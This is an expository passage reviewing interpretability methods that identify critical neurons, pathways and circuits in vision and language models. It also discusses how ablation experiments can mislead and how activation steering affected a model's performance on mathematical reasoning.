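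Scoring neurons one by one ignores how they work together. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, instead looked for a small set of channels that gives the same answer as the full network. They multiply each channel's output by a gate, λ, which cannot be negative. For one image, with the network's weights fixed, they adjust the gates to minimise:

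difference from the original output + γ × (sum of all gates)

The second term pushes gates towards zero, and γ sets how strongly. The channels whose gates stay open form the critical path. Wang and colleagues looked for these channels in the five convolutional layers of the classifier AlexNet. On ImageNet, the method can remove about 87% of VGG-16 without changing the prediction, and the resulting paths differ between classes.

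Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, pointed out that a small network can produce the same output as the original but work differently. Removing a neuron changes the sums in the next layer, which can switch on a neuron that was off. In the example above, c is off for the input (3, 1), but setting h₁ to zero raises c's sum from −2 to 2. A search that removes h₁ could then keep c in the path, even though c was off when the original network processed the input.

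Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm that deliberately keeps inactive neurons, to show how many of them pruning can switch on. It scores each neuron by activation times gradient, removes the lowest-scoring neuron that is still active, and repeats. An ordinary algorithm would remove the inactive neurons first because their scores are zero. When they are kept, many switch on as other neurons are removed. Khakzar and colleagues ran the algorithm on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images until 10% of the neurons remained. About 69% of the remaining neurons had been inactive on the original image.

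The 69% figure shows what can happen when the goal is to preserve the output. It does not estimate the error in Wang and colleagues' method, which starts with every gate at 1. With that starting point, about 8% of the selected neurons had been inactive, and the paths resembled those that Khakzar and colleagues obtained with integrated gradients. Paths from random starting values resembled them much less. The original method's sensible paths therefore depended partly on its starting values, a choice its designers had not discussed.

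### Selecting neurons by contribution

To fix this, Khakzar and colleagues propose ranking all neurons in the unaltered network by their contribution and keeping the top ones. They measure contribution by either the absolute value of activation times gradient or integrated gradients with 50 steps. A neuron that is off scores zero under both, so it can't enter the path. Because this is true by definition, other evidence is needed to show that the selected neurons are the important ones.

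One test switched off every neuron outside a path, then generated an image that maximised the class score. For a photograph of figs, with 2% of neurons kept, paths chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs. Most paths chosen by pruning produced images that resembled noise, but the version of Wang and colleagues' method with gates starting at 1 did not. These are single examples, so they illustrate the difference but don't measure its size.

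A larger test used each path to mark the most important pixels. The researchers removed those pixels from all the images and retrained the network. If the pixels carried the important information, accuracy should fall. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy as more pixels are removed, where lower is better.

| How the pixels were chosen | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap, photographs of bird species |
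|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, on neurons | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Integrated gradients, on neurons | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| Integrated gradients, directly on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM, an established method | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons worked much better than scoring pixels and about as well as Grad-CAM, which doesn't select a path. Khakzar and colleagues left paths chosen by pruning out of the comparison because they saw no sense in using them for this purpose. The results support selecting neurons by contribution as a way to find important pixels, but they don't directly show that this produces better paths than pruning.

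*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) also selects neurons by contribution, but separately in each layer. The method divides the predicted class's score among the neurons of the preceding layer according to how much each contributed, then divides those shares among the neurons of the layer before that, and so on back to the input. A neuron's share is its relevance, and the relevances in each layer add up to the class score. The critical decision path includes the most relevant neurons in each layer, added in order until their relevances sum to more than a chosen fraction of the score. For example, if the score is 10, the fraction is 0.8 and a layer's relevances are 5, 4, 2 and −1, the path includes the first two neurons.

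This path lists neurons by their contribution to a single prediction, whereas a cluster path records which inputs a layer groups together. To check that the neurons on the path affect the prediction, Xie and colleagues set either those neurons or all the others to zero and counted how many predictions changed. The table shows the results for a fraction of 0.9.

| Images and network | Neurons in the path | Predictions changed without the path | Predictions changed without the rest |
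|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, five-layer network | 17.2% | 97% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| House numbers, AlexNet | 38.2% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, VGG-16 | 65.9% | 99.9% | 13.2% |

The last column is more informative because removing a sixth of a network's neurons might ruin its predictions whichever neurons they were. In the CIFAR-10 network, keeping only the neurons on the path preserved nearly every prediction, even though more than four fifths of the neurons were removed. Many of the removed neurons were presumably already inactive, so removing them had no effect. On the ImageNet classes, the path had to include 98.8% of the neurons before removing the rest changed fewer than 1% of predictions, so it barely narrows down which neurons matter.

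Xie and colleagues designed these paths for software testing, where a good set of test images should exercise many different paths. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same selection rule to search for faults in a network.

### Do circuits belong to their tasks?

A set of neurons can be necessary for a prediction without explaining it. If we removed the layer that reads the input, every prediction would fail, but we would learn little about why the network made any one of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests whether the circuits that researchers find in language models have this weakness.

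They used six tasks:

- adding two-digit numbers;
- evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)";
- completing a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other, so that the model must name the recipient;
- answering a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object in a short passage;
- answering easy science exam questions;
- answering harder ones.

The five models were the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. For each task, the researchers built circuits as follows:

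1. Pair each of 1,000 prompts with an altered prompt that has a different answer, for example by changing the numbers in a sum.
2. Estimate how much the probability of the correct answer would change if one component took its activation from the other prompt.
3. Keep the 10% of components with the highest scores. This is the circuit for that prompt.
4. Put every component that appears in at least half of these circuits into the task's common circuit.

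They did this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and again for single MLP neurons. The models have 234 to 1,188 components and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. The estimates in step 2 came from two attribution methods. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference between the two activations by a gradient averaged over five points between the prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) uses a different gradient, computed as if the attention weights and some other parts of the calculation were constant.

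A prompt's **reuse** is the share of the components in its circuit that are also in the common circuit. If 17 of the 20 components are in the common circuit, the prompt's reuse is 85%.

**Necessity** measures how much more damage we do by removing the common circuit than by removing a random control set. The control has the same number of components, in the same mixture of types, from outside the circuit:

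necessity = (accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 80% when the control is removed and to 35% when the circuit is removed, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90, or 0.5.

The **specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when we remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when we remove each of the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that removing another task's circuit hurts the task about as much, on average, as removing its own. Li and Subramani measured all accuracies on 200 prompts they did not use to find the circuits.

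| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity (mean) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of whole components are thus stable from prompt to prompt but barely specific to their task. Circuits of single neurons are much more specific, but few neurons recur from one prompt to the next. The 4% is still far above chance, because almost no neuron would appear in half of the circuits if each circuit were a random 10% of the neurons.

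The size of the components explains part of the contrast. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so it easily outranks an attention head. The circuit that EAP-IG finds for addition in that model consists entirely of MLP blocks, about 24 of the model's 26. Any two circuits like this must share nearly all their parts, whatever their tasks. Only about two MLP blocks remain for the control, so it can't match the circuit in both size and type. The finding that such circuits are unspecific still holds, but their necessity scores are hard to interpret.

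Neuron circuits are also only partly specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55–72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Removing another task's circuit still reduced accuracy on these tasks by 26–31% on average.

### Which circuit is the right one?

The two attribution methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often select different parts for a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the Jaccard overlap between circuits, which is the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits overlapped by 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 for components, so changing the method altered a component circuit more than changing the task did.

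The low reuse of neurons could mean that a model uses different neurons for different prompts, or that the attribution scores are noisy and pick out different neurons by accident. A test with a sparse autoencoder in Gemma 2 2B supports the first explanation for one task. When Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that most prompts about the recipient of a gift had in common, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed each prompt's own highest-scoring 10% of features, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A list of the neurons that are important for a task on average can therefore omit the ones that produce a particular answer.

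Leaving out the components that a task's circuit shares with other tasks isolated a task-specific part only for addition. When the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more. In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. One of those heads attended mostly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Such general components could be needed for almost any answer.

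The same question applies to the memorisation circuits described earlier, because a connection needed for recall may be needed for every task. The study tested models of up to 4 billion parameters on tasks with short answers, so its results may not hold for larger models or longer chains of reasoning.

### Neurons that separate correct from incorrect reasoning

Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, increased or decreased activations instead of removing them. They had Qwen3-1.7B solve the same problems several times and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. For each MLP neuron, they averaged the activation over all the tokens of a solution and took the difference between correct and incorrect solutions. They selected the neurons with the largest differences among those whose average was positive in one group and negative in the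 other. Adjusting about 50 neurons, 0.03% of the total, worked best.

As the model solves a new problem, the method adds a fraction of each neuron's difference to its activation at every step, which pushes the neuron towards its value in correct solutions. The method does this only when a separate classifier predicts, from the model's activations on the question, that the model will fail. The table shows the share of problems solved on three sets of competition mathematics and one of school word problems.

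| Problems | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.8% | 60.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.9% | 54.5% |
| MATH-500 | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 88.3% | 89.1% |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the gains of 13 percentage points on the AIME problems, which amount to three more correct answers on each of two small sets (from 11 to 14 of 23 problems in 2024, and from 9 to 12 of 22 in 2025). The rise in accuracy on all ten mathematics and programming benchmarks is better evidence, although some of those benchmarks are extended versions of others. Neurons selected on AIME problems also helped with programming, which suggests that they aren't tied to particular mathematical content.

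Steering randomly chosen neurons reduced the AIME results to 8 of 23 and 6 of 22, so the choice of neurons mattered. The classifier also mattered, because steering on every problem raised the results by only two problems and one, to 13 and 10.

The experiment shows that changing these neurons can change whether an answer is correct, but not that their usual activations were the reason the model succeeded or failed. Incorrect solutions may be longer or more hesitantly worded, and the neurons could be responding to length or wording. Switching the neurons off during correct solutions would test whether those solutions depend on them. Pushing the same neurons in the opposite direction would be a stricter control than changing randomly chosen ones.

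### Heads that respond to the content of a scenario

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested whether language models answer everyday questions by applying an abstract rule or by relying on the particular objects involved. If Chicago is north of Ali and Ali turns around, Chicago is still north of Ali. The same is true of a painting, yet people and models answer correctly more often about cities than about nearby objects. In another scenario, Ali turns on the stove while something is on the table. Of the people asked, 79% recognised that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% recognised this about stew.

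The researchers tested attention heads, which they sometimes call neurons. For each scenario, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the answer, for example from north to south, and three that changed only an irrelevant detail, such as the painting to a mountain. While the model processed the original, they replaced a head's activation with its activation from one of these versions and estimated how much this changed the gap between the scores of the correct and incorrect answers. A head was content-sensitive if changing irrelevant details had more effect through it than changing the relation, and abstraction-sensitive if changing the relation had more effect.

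Researchers switched off growing numbers of content-sensitive, abstraction-sensitive or random heads in Gemma 4 12B. After each step, they checked how closely the model's pattern of easy and hard questions matched that of 142 people. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly weakened the match, while switching off abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than switching off random heads did. The order was the same on average across 15 models. The effects on the models' accuracy were similar but less clear.

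Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because both match patterns. The interventions support a narrower claim, that the resemblance depends on heads through which details of the scenario affect the answer. The heads' position could also explain the result, because content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and damage to an early layer affects everything after it. The random heads used for comparison came from all the remaining heads in the model and were not matched by layer. A control with heads from the same layers would show how much of the difference comes from position.

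The result also concerns models that make human-like mistakes. Gemma 4 12B averaged 61% accuracy and people averaged 71%, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% and resembled people less. The researchers did not examine DeepSeek-R1's attention heads, so a more accurate model might depend more on abstract relations.

### What removal can distort

Removing a part shows what the network does without it, which may differ from what the part did when it was present. One reason is that other parts can serve as backups. In the network with a maximum output of 5, removing h₁ lowers the output by 2 and removing h₂ lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 5. If each neuron could reach the limit alone, removing either one would not change the output, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. The same problem can occur in language models when a later attention head compensates for a missing one.

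One response is to remove components in groups, as Li and Subramani do, because a circuit and its backups may then disappear together. Another is to use the Shapley value or integrated gradients, which gave h₁ and h₂ credit for the part of the output that either could supply. But these measures divide credit among the neurons that could have produced the output, including a backup that would have made no difference on this occasion.

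Removing part of a network can also put it into a state that no real input would produce. Later layers were not trained on such states, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the missing part's function. Khakzar and colleagues defend zero as a natural value for ReLU neurons because a neuron outputs zero when its feature is absent. But their experiments show that zeroing many neurons can activate others that should be off. Zero has no such meaning for an attention head or a whole MLP block, and Li and Subramani call it an arbitrary value.

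They therefore repeated their main experiments with mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average over the altered prompts. For component circuits, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97. The specificity gaps remained small for components, at 1.6 and 6.9 points, and large for neurons, at 36.1 and 30.7. The contrast between the two kinds of circuit thus doesn't depend on setting activations to zero. The agreement is less reassuring about unnatural states, because both methods overwrite nearly every MLP block in the Gemma models, which might make a model fail at any task.

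A neuron's average activation may be a value it never produces, such as 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. Researchers can instead insert the activation from another real prompt, so that each value is one the neuron has produced. The combination of values may still be new to the network. As in the search for memorisation circuits, a swap also cannot reveal processing that both prompts share.

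When Khakzar and colleagues use a path to mark important pixels, they avoid unnatural states by holding every neuron outside the path at its original value. This keeps inactive neurons from switching on and leaves the output for the image unchanged. But the neurons outside the path still contribute to that output, so this procedure cannot show whether the path could produce the answer without them.
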